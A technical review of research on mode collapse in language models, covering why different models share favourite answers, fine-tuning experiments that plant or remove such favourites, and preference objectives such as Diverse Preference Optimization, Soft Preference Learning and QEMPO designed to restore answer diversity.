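"Serendipity", by contrast, never appeared in 199 valid answers from the OLMo 3.1 32B base model, but after SFT it was the top answer, at 14%. Parikh found the word in 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples, including 21 times as the output of an invented random-word tool. DPO then cut its share to 7% and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%, so the open model did not end up with the panel's preference. Even so, alignment data can introduce at least one favourite that many developers' models share.

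### Which shared cause?

Overlapping pretraining text would be the simplest explanation for the agreement, but word frequency alone cannot account for it. Parikh found that in only 14 of 96 categories was the models' favourite answer also the one most common in general text. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" in general text, yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. If the models chose words in proportion to their frequency, the favourites would average 12% of answers, but they averaged 63%. This does not rule out pretraining, because a base model learns which words follow a request for a vegetable, and their overall frequency is a poor guide to that.

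Training on other models' outputs, as in Olmo 3's SFT on answers from QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT models, could also spread a favourite answer from one developer's models to another's. Figures from Jiang and colleagues are consistent with post-training having a strong influence on similarity. Meta's instruct versions of Llama 3.1 at 70 and 405 billion parameters had an average similarity of 0.81. The 70B instruct model had a similarity of only 0.76 with Tulu 3 70B, which another developer post-trained from the same base model. Tulu 3 was closer to three versions of GPT-4o, at 0.78 to 0.80.

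Those differences are small, and a model with more varied answers tends to have lower similarity scores with every other model. Llama's answers were more varied than GPT-4o's. Dividing each score by the square root of the other model's similarity to itself roughly corrects for this. Tulu 3 is then still closer to two of the three GPT-4o versions than to Llama, so a model evidently isn't always most similar to one that shares its base model.

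Later training also had a large effect on how closely two DeepSeek models matched the other models. Both were built from the V3 base model, with no separate pretraining run, but Parikh measured 1.61 bits for one and 3.23 for the other, and their most frequent answers differed in 40 of 96 categories.

If copying between models is an important cause of their agreement, agreement should grow as more model-written text enters training. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. When the models listed unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between different providers' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 prompts from Jiang and colleagues, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

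Human habits are unlikely to have changed that much in three years, but copying is only one possible reason for the trend. Developers may have adopted similar training methods, or newer models may fit the same human text better. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate copying from shared data or methods. They also embedded each list of uses as a single text, so some of the fall could come from the lists' formats becoming more similar. Parikh, using exact word matching, found no clear overall trend across six major developers after separating small models from large ones.

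Similar preference data is another possible cause, since raters at different companies may share a taste for familiar text. Jiang and colleagues tested how well models agree with people by collecting 25 human ratings per answer and comparing the averages with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four judge models. The match was weaker for answers of similar quality and for answers that divided the raters. The study is sometimes cited, including by Parikh, as finding that reward models and automated judges favour common answers, but it did not test that.

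Some weakening is inevitable, because answers of nearly equal quality leave little real difference for any scorer to detect. A scorer can also disagree with people without preferring common answers. Reward models' errors could push different developers' models towards the same favourite only if the reward models shared those errors, since independent random errors would push them towards different favourites. In the Olmo and Tulu lines that Parikh tested, the preference stage moved answers towards the panel's favourites much less than SFT did, or moved them slightly away.

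### Comparing base models with each other

To separate these causes, researchers could give base models from different developers the same prompts, with the same openings and sampling settings, and compare their most common answers. They would then repeat the test on the aligned version of each model. If the base models' answers already matched as much as the aligned models' answers do, pretraining would be the likely cause. If the most common answer differed across the base models but was the same across the aligned models, the cause would be post-training.

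Jiang and colleagues left testing base models to future work. Fortier and colleagues made a small version of that comparison with three base models and got mixed results. The models' most common metaphors for doubt and language matched, but those for time and nostalgia did not. Samanta and colleagues reported that distributions of random numbers transfer between model families, which also hints at a common source, though this result has the selection problem already described.

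Parikh's four base models come from three developers and could support a larger test, but the published analysis compares each with the finished assistants, not with the other base models. Even if the base models gave the same answers, that would not show that pretraining itself narrows answers. The models might be reproducing human favourites as often as people choose them, or they might have learned those favourites from chatbot text in their pretraining data.

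## Fine-tuning experiments that try to plant or remove a favourite answer

Unlike surveys of finished models, fine-tuning experiments can separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, because the researcher keeps the base model fixed and changes only the examples. If a few examples could plant any favourite answer, fine-tuning data alone would be enough to cause mode collapse. Changes after pretraining would have little chance of undoing a favourite such as the river if no amount of data could shift it.

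### Teaching only the form of a metaphor

Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 requests and answers from LIMA, a small instruction dataset, and 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 metaphors used the five test topics or the images under study. The team then asked the fine-tuned model for 100 metaphors on each test topic.

Learning the form of a metaphor was enough to bring out the model's favourite image for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, but its images for hope varied more. In a check that updated all the model's weights, 79% of the nostalgia metaphors used a photograph and 57% of the time metaphors used a river, but only 20% of the doubt metaphors used a shadow. The model can't have copied these images from the 30 metaphors it was fine-tuned on, which is good evidence that some preferences predate fine-tuning.

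The main runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The favourite's share in these runs averaged 39% over the five topics at top-p 0.9 and 30% without top-p, so top-p sampling accounts for some of the concentration. When the 30 metaphors used a less common form, "Like [image], [topic] is", the model's favourites were similar but less dominant.

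### Planting a single example

Next, the team added one metaphor about each test topic to the training set, paired with the request they would use in the test. They trained separate models on the most common image from the first experiment, the second most common, the sixth most common, and a food image that the model had never produced. In the food version, time was a sandwich, language a potluck, nostalgia a cupcake, doubt a piece of sushi and hope an ice cream.

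With one planted example, the most common image reached 48% to 92% of answers, depending on the topic. The sixth most common reached only 1% to 12%, and the food images never appeared. Training all the weights instead of LoRA matrices gave the same result for food. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT data can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it.

The prompted base models often used the sixth image for time, the thief, but its share was 12% or less after fine-tuning on one example. So a strong association in pretraining does not guarantee that an image will be easy to amplify. The image's rank after the model has learned the form seems to be a better guide.

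The conclusion also conflicts with another result in the same paper. When the team repeated the sandwich metaphor in the training set, the model adopted it after five to seven copies, less than 1% of the set. So "amplified but not introduced" is accurate for one example but not for seven. Fortier and colleagues reply that even one copy is a generous test, because models converge on many answers that never occur in their alignment data. That is a fair argument about where favourites come from, but it has little bearing on whether a later fix can work, since a developer can add as many examples as necessary.

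### How far one example moves the odds

The one-copy and seven-copy results could have the same cause. In the runs that trained all the weights, one river example raised the river's share from 57% to 90%, which multiplied its odds by about 6.8, from 1.33 to 9. Suppose the sandwich began with a probability of one in 100,000 and one example also multiplied its odds by 6.8. Its probability would rise to about 7 in 100,000, and more than 99% of 100-answer sets would contain no sandwich. If each copy multiplied the odds by 6.8, six copies would make them roughly even.

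The starting probability is invented, and real copies may not multiply the odds so regularly. On the other topics, one example of the favourite multiplied its odds by between 0.8 and 3.5. Still, the calculation shows that the model may have learned something from the example even if no sandwiches appear in its answers. Top-p sampling makes small gains even harder to see because it discards unlikely words.

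*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) also found that prior knowledge affects how fast models learn during fine-tuning. It trained models on pairs of medical terms and their code numbers, and the models were faster and more accurate at learning the pairs they already partly knew. The study treats learning as a rate rather than as success or failure, which fits the effect of the number of copies better than a fixed barrier does.

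When all the weights were trained on the failed food examples, the usual favourite became less common on every topic, and its average share fell from 43% to 26%. The photograph dropped from 79% of nostalgia metaphors to 32%, although no cupcakes appeared. With LoRA, the average share of the most common image fell less, from 39% to 32%. Without repeated training runs, it is hard to know how much of this was chance, but an odd example may make a favourite less common even when it fails to replace it.

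Fortier and colleagues suggest that diversifying instruction data might not directly solve the problem, but their experiment doesn't test that idea well. Diversifying the data would mean adding many plausible metaphors about time, whereas the team planted one image at a time and, in the repeated version, used identical copies. They acknowledge that they tested one base model, one task and a small dataset, and did not try several different examples of the same image or a shift across the whole dataset. Parikh's census of one-word answers also provides a counterexample, in which "serendipity" became OLMo 3.1 32B's top choice after SFT although the base model had never given it.

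### Training on thousands of human answers

Skobelev and colleagues asked whether a model's answers stay too narrow once it has enough examples of how people answer. They measured this with the collision ratio R, which is the chance that two model answers match divided by the chance that two human answers match. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse.

Suppose 36 of 60 people favour a policy and 24 oppose it. Two people picked at random from this group agree 51% of the time. A model that answers "favour" with probability 0.9 and "oppose" otherwise gives the same answer twice 82% of the time, so R is 0.82/0.51, or about 1.6.

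The study fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, two Gemma models from Google and two Qwen3.5 models from Alibaba, each with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. The training data came from three opinion surveys: the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a person's age, sex, education and similar traits, then gave a question with lettered options. The researchers read the probability of each letter directly from the model.

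Median collision ratios across the three surveys were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Highest after any amount of fine-tuning | With all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05–2.42 | 1.92–1.95 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28–2.92 | 2.19–2.72 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61–2.02 | 1.18–1.97 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99–1.10 | 1.34–2.22 | 0.99–1.02 |

Before fine-tuning, three of the models had about a third to two thirds as many effective choices as humans. After more than roughly 3,000 training examples, the median was within 10% of the human level for every model on every survey. Each example is one person's answer to one question, so 3,000 examples give about eight answers for each of the 376 questions from the General Social Survey. The test on that survey covered 18,270 combinations of a question and a demographic group. Most of those combinations had no training example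 at that point, so the models must have applied what they learned about a question to other groups.

A model could score a ratio of 1 even if it swapped the shares for "favour" and "oppose", so the team also measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the human one. The median distance was between 0.32 and 0.76 before fine-tuning, and between 0.06 and 0.11 after fine-tuning on all the data. These models had learned much of the human distribution as well as its spread, though the full training set for the General Social Survey contained 4.7 million examples.

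### Why a little data can make collapse worse

Qwen3.5 2B began close to the human level, but small amounts of fine-tuning made its answers much narrower. On the General Social Survey, its median ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before recovering.

Errors from small samples can raise a model's collision probability, the chance that two sampled answers match, even when the errors cancel on average. Suppose people split evenly between two answers. One small training sample might produce a model with an 80 to 20 split, and another a model with a 20 to 80 split. The average of the two models is correct, but each has a collision probability of 0.68 when the target is 0.5.

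The paper separates the expected excess in collision probability into three parts. The first two, variation between training runs and the square of the average error, both push towards collapse. The third is positive if the model, on average, gives too much probability to answers that are already popular, and negative if it gives too much to rare ones. Fine-tuning on a limited sample can therefore leave a model too narrow or too varied.

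Skobelev and colleagues trained small models to favour 32 common tokens, then fine-tuned them on 500 sequences from an artificial language. The models were about 5.2 times as repetitive as that language before fine-tuning and still about 4.5 times as repetitive afterwards, but for a different reason. At first, they all shared nearly the same bias. After fine-tuning, most of the excess repetition came from differences between runs, each of which had become overconfident in its own way. A model that remains narrow after fine-tuning may thus have lost its original preference and picked up a new one from too little data.

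### People held out, but not questions

The survey experiment withheld some respondents from training, but it included every question. When the models were compared only with the withheld respondents, the final median ratios were still between 1.01 and 1.05. The range was 1.03 to 1.08 for a smaller set of people whose answers were not used to monitor training either. This rules out simple copying of individual respondents. But the models had trained on other people's answers to the same questions, so the study cannot show that variety would carry over to a new question.

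The same limit applies to the second human dataset, CodeNet, a collection of programming problems and submitted solutions. Skobelev and colleagues withheld individual solutions, not problems. They measured similarity by converting each program into a tree of its parts and counting the edits needed to turn one tree into another. On the same problems before and after fine-tuning, the median ratios changed as follows:

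| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.035 | 0.971 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.637 | 0.974 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.740 | 0.915 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.844 | 1.003 |

All four moved closer to 1, although the change for Gemma 2 was negligible. This extends the result from single letters to whole programs, and from models that were too narrow to models that were too varied. The quality of the programs is less certain, because the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while a model's program only had to be readable as Python. The starting figure for Qwen3.5 4B is also uncertain, because only 13.5% of its outputs met that standard before fine-tuning.

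### What the collision bound guarantees

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the collision gap, the difference between the model's collision probability C(q) and the target's C(p):

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The KL divergence here averages over answers from the target population p. The proof scores each pair of answers 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Replacing pairs from the population with pairs from the model changes the average score by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. The divergence for pairs is twice the divergence for single answers, so the average score changes by at most the square root of the single-answer divergence. The same proof works for any similarity score between 0 and 1.

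A model that closely matches the population's answers therefore cannot be badly collapsed. SFT on human answers trains the model towards this match, so nothing in its objective makes collapse permanent. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will get close enough, and its bound can be loose. For example, a population with ten effective answers has a collision probability of 0.1. A KL divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 0.1, so the bound permits the model a collision probability of 0.2, or only five effective answers.

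The true loss depends on the shape of the distribution. With ten equally likely answers, a divergence of 0.01 can raise one of them from 10% to at most about 15%, which leaves more than nine effective answers. The loss can be larger if the target has one common answer, with probability 31.6%, and very many rare ones. This distribution also has about ten effective answers, but the same divergence can raise the common answer to 38.4%, which leaves fewer than seven.

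The limit soon becomes useless as texts get longer, because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average divergence of 0.01 per token comes to 3 over 300 tokens, and the square root of 3 is greater than 1, the largest gap possible. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore gives no useful figure for their programming results.

### Why both studies can be right

The planting experiment tests whether one example can make a model give an answer it almost never gave before. The survey experiment tests whether thousands of examples can rebalance answers that the prompt already lists. Even a survey option the model rarely chooses appears in the prompt with a letter beside it, and the researchers compare only the probabilities of those letters. In the planting experiment, the model could finish a sentence about time in any way, and "sandwich" was only one of the possibilities.

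The training targets also differed. Skobelev and colleagues trained on samples from a known population, so each common answer appeared in the training data roughly as often as people gave it. Fortier and colleagues had no human distribution of time metaphors to match. They trained their model on 30 metaphors about other topics and one about time, which is hardly enough information for it to learn how often the sandwich metaphor should appear.

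The two results are therefore compatible. The planting experiment supports an origin in pretraining for some preferences, while the survey experiment shows that further training can remove preferences from a finished model. Fine-tuning can also remove favourites on tasks with one correct answer. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025), light fine-tuning removed the spikes at common numbers in a counting task, and it helped more on tasks where familiar answers interfered than on tasks where they did not. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 Instruct line also recovered some diversity when its developers retrained a collapsed checkpoint.

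None of these experiments directly tested whether fine-tuning can make the river metaphors more varied. A closer test would fine-tune a model on several hundred metaphors written by people, then measure the quality and variety of its metaphors on topics missing from the training set.

### Random names, fruits and biographies

An earlier experiment tested whether variety carries over from one task to another. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B to match a target distribution over answers. The target was an even spread for random numbers from 1 to 10, and a sample of 200 names from American birth records for English first names.

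Before fine-tuning, Gemma gave the name Anya about 40% of the time. Over 1,000 requests, Llama gave 129 different names before fine-tuning and 490 afterwards. A sample of 1,000 real births contained 714 different names. Most of the names the fine-tuned models gave were not among the 200 in the training sample, so the models had learned to draw more widely, not just to repeat those names.

The team then used six tasks, including countries, fruits and occupations, and trained on five at a time. The entropy of the answers rose on the sixth task in every case, but for countries and fruits it rose much less than when the training had included that task.

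In a harder test, the team had Llama write 1,000 fictional biographies after training it on the six short-answer tasks. The name Evelyn appeared 11 times, down from 284 before training, and the birth year 1985 appeared 211 times, down from 764. But 1985 was still the most common year, and 76% of the subjects were women, down from 97%. When the team trained the model on a balanced set of biographical details, the split between women and men became nearly even. Training on the short-answer tasks therefore weakened many favourites, but correcting the strongest biases required examples from the biography task itself.

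Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues note that their method needs a set of valid answers to train on, so it does not apply directly to open-ended writing, where the possibilities are practically endless. The descriptions of achievements in the biographies also became more varied in wording, though not necessarily in ideas.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) also found partial transfer when it tested 12 models on 102 open-ended requests for random items. In 1,101 of the 1,224 combinations of prompt and model, training increased the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability. The variety of complete answers improved less consistently. When asked for a weekday, Qwen3 14B chose Wednesday 80% of the time before training. After training, it spread its answers over several days and chose the most common one roughly 40% of the time.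 Llama models changed less.

*Sample What You Say* (2026) trained models to sample from probabilities stated in the prompt, such as the mix of coloured balls in an urn. Training removed 80% to 92% of the excess error on new prompts from the two training tasks and 61% to 72% on a third task not used in training. These tasks had at most six answer options, and the prompt supplied the right distribution, which a request for a metaphor does not.

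### New questions and free text

Several survey studies tested models on questions withheld from training. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) used 3,362 questions and reduced the gap between model and human answers by up to 46% compared with other methods. The improvement extended to surveys and population groups outside the training data. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found that new questions were somewhat harder for the trained models than new countries, so results from new respondents alone probably overstate how well such training generalises.

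Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested Llama 3.2 1B on listed options and free text. The first dataset had 1,506 opinion questions, with 15% reserved for testing. Jo measured error by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability is misplaced and how far along the scale of options it must move. Training reduced the average error on the test questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Choosing the single best temperature for all questions reduced it only to 0.17.

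Jo tried eight topics and found that training on one improved results on another in nearly every pairing. Some of the largest gains came when a model trained on politics or COVID-19 answered questions about trust in institutions. People's opinions on these topics are related, so the result is better evidence about related opinions than about variety in general.

Training also improved free-text answers to new questions, but they matched human answers far less closely than in the surveys with listed options, where the match was nearly perfect. Jo used questions from *Family Feud*, a game show in which 100 people name, for example, something that people read besides books. On new questions, total variation distance fell from about 0.74 to 0.67, so about two thirds of the probability was still in the wrong place. The share of questions on which the model gave none of the human answers fell from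 30% to 20%, compared with 10% on questions from the training set.

The game-show training also made some of the model's other writing worse. The model left about a third of its short stories unfinished and more often wrote about a girl in a village. Its jokes became more varied but consistently lacked punchlines. Jo suggests that training on answers of a few words taught the model to stop early. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues found no substantial loss on a general test of writing and reasoning, possibly because they trained larger models for at most 50 steps, whereas Jo allowed up to 50 passes through the data.

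### Keeping variety while teaching the form

A developer could avoid losing variety in the first round of fine-tuning, rather than restore it to a finished assistant. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained base models on more than 40 sources of varied data, including survey responses, poems and random draws. Each training sequence describes a task and then gives several interchangeable outputs in random order. Training penalises the model for giving a low probability to any of these outputs, including the first, which it has to predict from the description alone. The model therefore does best by spreading its probability over all the outputs that fit the task.

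They tested three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the base model in the planting experiments, on data sources held out of training. They applied the same penalty to the outputs recorded in those sources, which ranged from people's survey answers to chatbot replies and chemistry data. On multiple-choice tasks, the trained models did better than their base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. On free text, they matched the base models in 28 of 33 comparisons, did better in four and did worse in one. The developers' instruction-tuned versions usually did worse than the base models.

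Fine-tuning can therefore teach a base model to follow a described task without the usual loss of variety. The comparison with ordinary assistants is imperfect, because the test prompts included examples from the new task and the model was trained on other data instead of chat data. To make a general assistant, a developer would still have to teach the model to hold a conversation, and later preference tuning could narrow its answers again.

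## Reward models and preference objectives changed to favour diversity

Developers can try to keep preference tuning from narrowing a model's answers by changing what that stage rewards. In theory, the right reward makes a rare good answer as likely as a common one, regardless of their probabilities under the reference model. Several teams have trained models with objectives based on this idea. They all started from models that had been through SFT, and most of those models had also been through preference tuning. Some of the papers call these starting points "base models", so a reported gain over a "base model" may be a gain over a finished assistant rather than a pretrained model.

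### Preferring a rare good answer

When developers build DPO's training pairs from a model's own answers, they commonly use the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only how these pairs are chosen.

For each training prompt, a reward model scores a pool of answers sampled from the language model. Answers near the top of the range of scores form one group, and answers near the bottom form another. A setting called ρ determines how near, as a percentage of the range. The least common answer in the top group becomes the preferred one, and the most common answer in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.

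Suppose the pool for a metaphor about time contains four different answers, with these invented values:

| Answer | Reward | Probability under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Time is a river | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Time is a glacier | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Time is money | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Time is a spoon | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The rewards span 0.60, so with ρ at 25%, the top group contains the answers within 0.15 of the best score, the river and the glacier. The bottom group contains money and the spoon. The method therefore selects the glacier as the preferred answer and money as the rejected one. Ordinary DPO, or this method with ρ at zero, would select the river and the spoon.

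Training then minimises the usual DPO loss:

−log σ(β log[p(c)/ref(c)] − β log[p(d)/ref(d)])

Here c is the preferred answer, d is the rejected one, p and ref are the probabilities under the tuned and reference models, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The loss falls as the glacier becomes more likely relative to money than it was at the start.

The river is a popular answer that also scores well, so it is in neither half of this pair and training doesn't directly push it down. It becomes less likely only if other answers become more likely. For tasks where every acceptable answer earns the same reward, Lanchantin and colleagues instead use the rarest acceptable answer as the preferred half of the pair and the most common one as the rejected half, so training directly pushes down the most common answer.

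Their first task worked this way. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format, and gave a reward of 1 for any answer in that format. The untrained model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. They then drew 10,000 answers from each trained model and divided the number of different names, cities or occupations by the number of correctly formatted answers:

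| Model | Average share of different entries | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, untrained | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO, new answers sampled during training | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization, same regime | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The abstract's figure of 45.6% more diverse than DPO is a difference in percentage points. The share was more than six times DPO's. DPO did particularly badly here because the pairs come from the model being trained, so each loss of variety also narrows the next round of training data. When the pairs were collected once at the start, DPO's share was 20.4%.

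The gain over the untrained model is also larger than it looks from the percentages, because fewer than half of the untrained model's answers counted and repeats become more common as the number of answers grows. The untrained model gave about 1,390 different first names, and the trained model about 5,190. But the reward only checked the format, so a made-up city gets the same reward as a real one. Lanchantin and colleagues also scored the answers with a general reward model, ArmoRM, and both models averaged 0.141.

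The second task asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The team trained on 5,000 titles and tested on 1,000 others, so the results show that the effect carries over to new prompts of the same form. At ρ = 30%, the new method's lists were 13.6% more diverse than the untrained model's and 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, but their reward was 6.4% lower than DPO's. For "The Eyes of the World", 11 of DPO's 16 lists included "witness" and 10 included "global". The new method used 58 different words, compared with 31 for DPO, and had the same average reward.

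Some of those words, such as "prophecy", "amulet" and "maelstrom", suggest different stories. To test whether the stories differed, the team had the untrained Llama model write a paragraph from each list. The average number of different words was 814 with lists from the new method, 708 with DPO's and 766 with the untrained model's own lists. The gain over DPO was therefore 15%, much smaller than the 74.6% that the abstract describes as an increase in story diversity. Word counts also can't show whether the plots changed.

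The team tried three ways to decide which answers are common. Compared with the untrained model, using the model's own probability for each answer gave 35.1% more different words, using word frequency gave 15.7% more, and asking a larger language model to judge gave 2% more. All three also raised the reward. The judge might have selected for ideas rather than vocabulary, so counting words might not capture its full effect.

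Because the method trains on the model's own samples, it can't reward a good answer that never appears among them. Repeated sampling during training helps if the first successes make other rare answers more likely, which may be why training this way produced the most varied names.

### Separate weights for variety and the reference model

Soft Preference Learning changes the objective instead of the pairs. As the earlier analysis of the KL penalty showed, one coefficient controls both the reward for spreading out and the pull towards the reference model. Slocum and colleagues give the first a weight of α and the second a weight of β:

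average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy with the reference model

The cross-entropy is minus the average of log ref(y) over the tuned model's answers. The optimum is then

p*(y) ∝ ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

and ordinary RLHF is the case where α equals β. Suppose the reference model favours "river" over "glacier" by 87 to 1 and the rewards are equal. The optimum keeps that ratio when α = β, reduces it to about 9.3 to 1 when α is twice β, and to about 1.6 to 1 when α is ten times β. The river stays ahead, but by very little at the highest setting.

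The same change works without a separate reward model. The loss for a pair becomes −log σ(α log[p(c)/p(d)] − β log[ref(c)/ref(d)]).

Slocum and colleagues call α/β a global temperature, because the optimum is the ordinary DPO optimum with each whole answer's probability raised to the power β/α and rescaled. They argue that raising this temperature is safer than raising the usual one, which acts on one token at a time, because it keeps whole answers in the same order of likelihood, so the best answer remains the most likely.

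This argument is weaker than it looks, because enough unlikely answers can together take most of the probability. Suppose a model starts with a sensible word 99% of the time, and that word has only one possible continuation. The other 1% of the time, the model starts with a nonsense word, followed by one of 10,000 equally likely continuations. At a token-level temperature of 2, the nonsense answers get about 9% of the probability. At an exact global temperature of 2, they get about 91%, even though the sensible answer is still the most likely single answer.

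The trained models nevertheless stayed mostly coherent at global temperatures as high as 11, probably because training compared only pairs of fluent answers and stopped well short of the optimum. Xiao and colleagues had a similar problem with their entropy-based penalty, which produced gibberish until they restricted it to plausible answers.

For the chat experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct on a set of human preferences and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 new prompts from the same dataset. They plotted each of three diversity measures against each of three quality measures. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine combinations, and in six of them it also beat every alternative sampling method they tried.

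The three diversity measures partly address whether the ideas changed. They were embedding distance and a judge model's ratings of logical disagreement and variety of content. Embedding distance and logical disagreement rose steadily with global temperature. Variety of content changed less, and it fell at the highest settings. So there is some evidence that the positions became more varied, but less evidence that the content did.

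A further experiment used mathematics, where varied approaches can be more useful than varied wording. It started with a version of Mistral 7B after SFT and trained it on general chat and reasoning preferences. On the hardest school problems, the new method solved 10% more than ordinary DPO when each model had 128 attempts, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, so the extra variety is a disadvantage for a user who wants a single answer to an easy question.

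### Removing the reference model

Pushing α/β higher reduces the reference model's influence, and setting β to zero removes it. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, arrive at that case from another direction. They look for the distribution with the highest entropy whose average reward is at least as high as that of ordinary RLHF. The answer is

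p*(y) ∝ exp(λ r(y))

where λ is the multiplier that enforces the quality requirement. There is no ref(y), so two answers with the same reward are equally likely at the optimum however strongly pretraining or SFT favoured one of them. The method is called QEMPO. A variant, QEMPO-KL, adds a limit on the distance from the reference model.

In theory, QEMPO is the most direct remedy for collapse onto an answer the reference model already favoured, but it does little to preserve answers that raters like slightly less. Pan and colleagues set 1/λ to 0.004. If the reward equals the log of the raters' preference odds, a 51 to 49 split between two answers makes the optimal policy about 22,000 times as likely to give the one the majority prefers, so it still collapses, even though the reference model is no longer the cause.

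When trained on preference pairs, both versions use a loss of the same form as Soft Preference Learning. QEMPO's loss is the one above with α = 1/λ and β = 0. With the published settings, QEMPO-KL's loss corresponds to α = 0.014 and β = 0.01, a global temperature of 1.4. The derivation differs from that of Slocum and colleagues but the form of the loss does not, although Pan and colleagues present their objective as distinct. They also fix λ in advance rather than adjusting it until the quality requirement holds, so the theoretical guarantee does not apply to the trained model.

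They tested four Instruct models after training on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. The table shows semantic diversity, then quality as GPT-4o scored it on the questions in MT-Bench, a chat test:

| Starting model | Before | Ordinary RLHF | Soft Preference Learning | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.2 / 6.00 | 28.7 / 6.30 | 30.1 / 6.29 | 30.2 / 6.54 | 30.1 / 6.43 |
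| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.5 / 5.32 | 29.1 / 5.68 | 30.8 / 5.15 | 30.8 / 5.82 | 30.6 / 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.0 / 7.78 | 27.4 / 7.90 | 30.3 / 7.82 | 28.3 / 7.92 | 28.1 / 7.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6 / 7.67 | 27.7 / 7.80 | 27.4 / 6.71 | 28.7 / 7.84 | 30.7 / 7.31 |

QEMPO beat ordinary RLHF on both measures for all four models. But its gains in diversity over the starting models were small, and the largest model became slightly less diverse. QEMPO-KL made that model more diverse but lowered its quality.

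Soft Preference Learning raised both diversity and quality on the two Qwen models. On the smaller Llama model it raised diversity but lowered quality, and on the larger one it lowered both. Pan and colleagues blame the separation of the two weights, but QEMPO-KL separates them in the same way. A poor choice of weights is a more likely explanation, and their description of the set-up doesn't list the ones they used for Soft Preference Learning. The comparison between QEMPO and ordinary RLHF also doesn't isolate the effect of removing the reference model, because QEMPO used an exponent of 250 on the reward and RLHF used 100, which made QEMPO respond more strongly to differences in quality.

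In a separate experiment, Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 12,000 mathematics problems, sampling new answers throughout. Entropy rose too far and the reward dropped sharply, because the model could reduce its loss by becoming more random whenever its answers were wrong. This is the nonsense problem from the earlier example. They fixed it by applying the entropy term only when the answers were correct. With this change, the model solved about as many problems as the RLHF model on the first attempt and more when it had many attempts, especially on harder problems.

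### Rewarding quality and difference together

Reinforcement learning can also measure variety directly among the answers it samples. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Li and colleagues' DARLING (2025) changes the score by multiplying each answer's reward by its average distance from the other answers in the group, on a scale from 0 to 1, according to *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026). The distance comes from a small classifier that Li and colleagues trained on 1,000 human judgements of whether two answers differ in meaning.

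For example, a group of eight metaphors might contain seven about rivers, each with a reward of 0.9, and one about a glacier, with a reward of 0.7. If the classifier assigns a distance of 0 to two metaphors on the same subject and 1 to two on different subjects, each river metaphor has an average distance of 1/7 from the others and scores 0.13. The glacier metaphor scores 0.7, so training makes it more likely. Once the group is split four and four, the river metaphors score 0.51 and the glacier metaphors 0.40, so training favours rivers. In large groups with no KL penalty, the two kinds score equally when about 56% of answers are about rivers.

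The reward adjusts as the mixture changes, whereas a fixed bonus for glaciers could make them the new cliché. Because the score compares meanings, rewording the same river metaphor should not raise it, provided the classifier recognises the metaphor. Multiplication works only with positive rewards, because being different makes a negative score worse, so a developer would have to rescale a reward model that gives negative scores.

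The same calculation can favour a wrong answer when a question has only one correct answer. If seven of eight answers are correct with a reward of 0.9 each, and the eighth is wrong but still receives 0.3 from an imperfect reward model, the correct ones score 0.13 each and the wrong one scores 0.3, so training would favour the wrong one. A program that gives wrong answers a reward of zero prevents this, but no such program exists for most open conversation.

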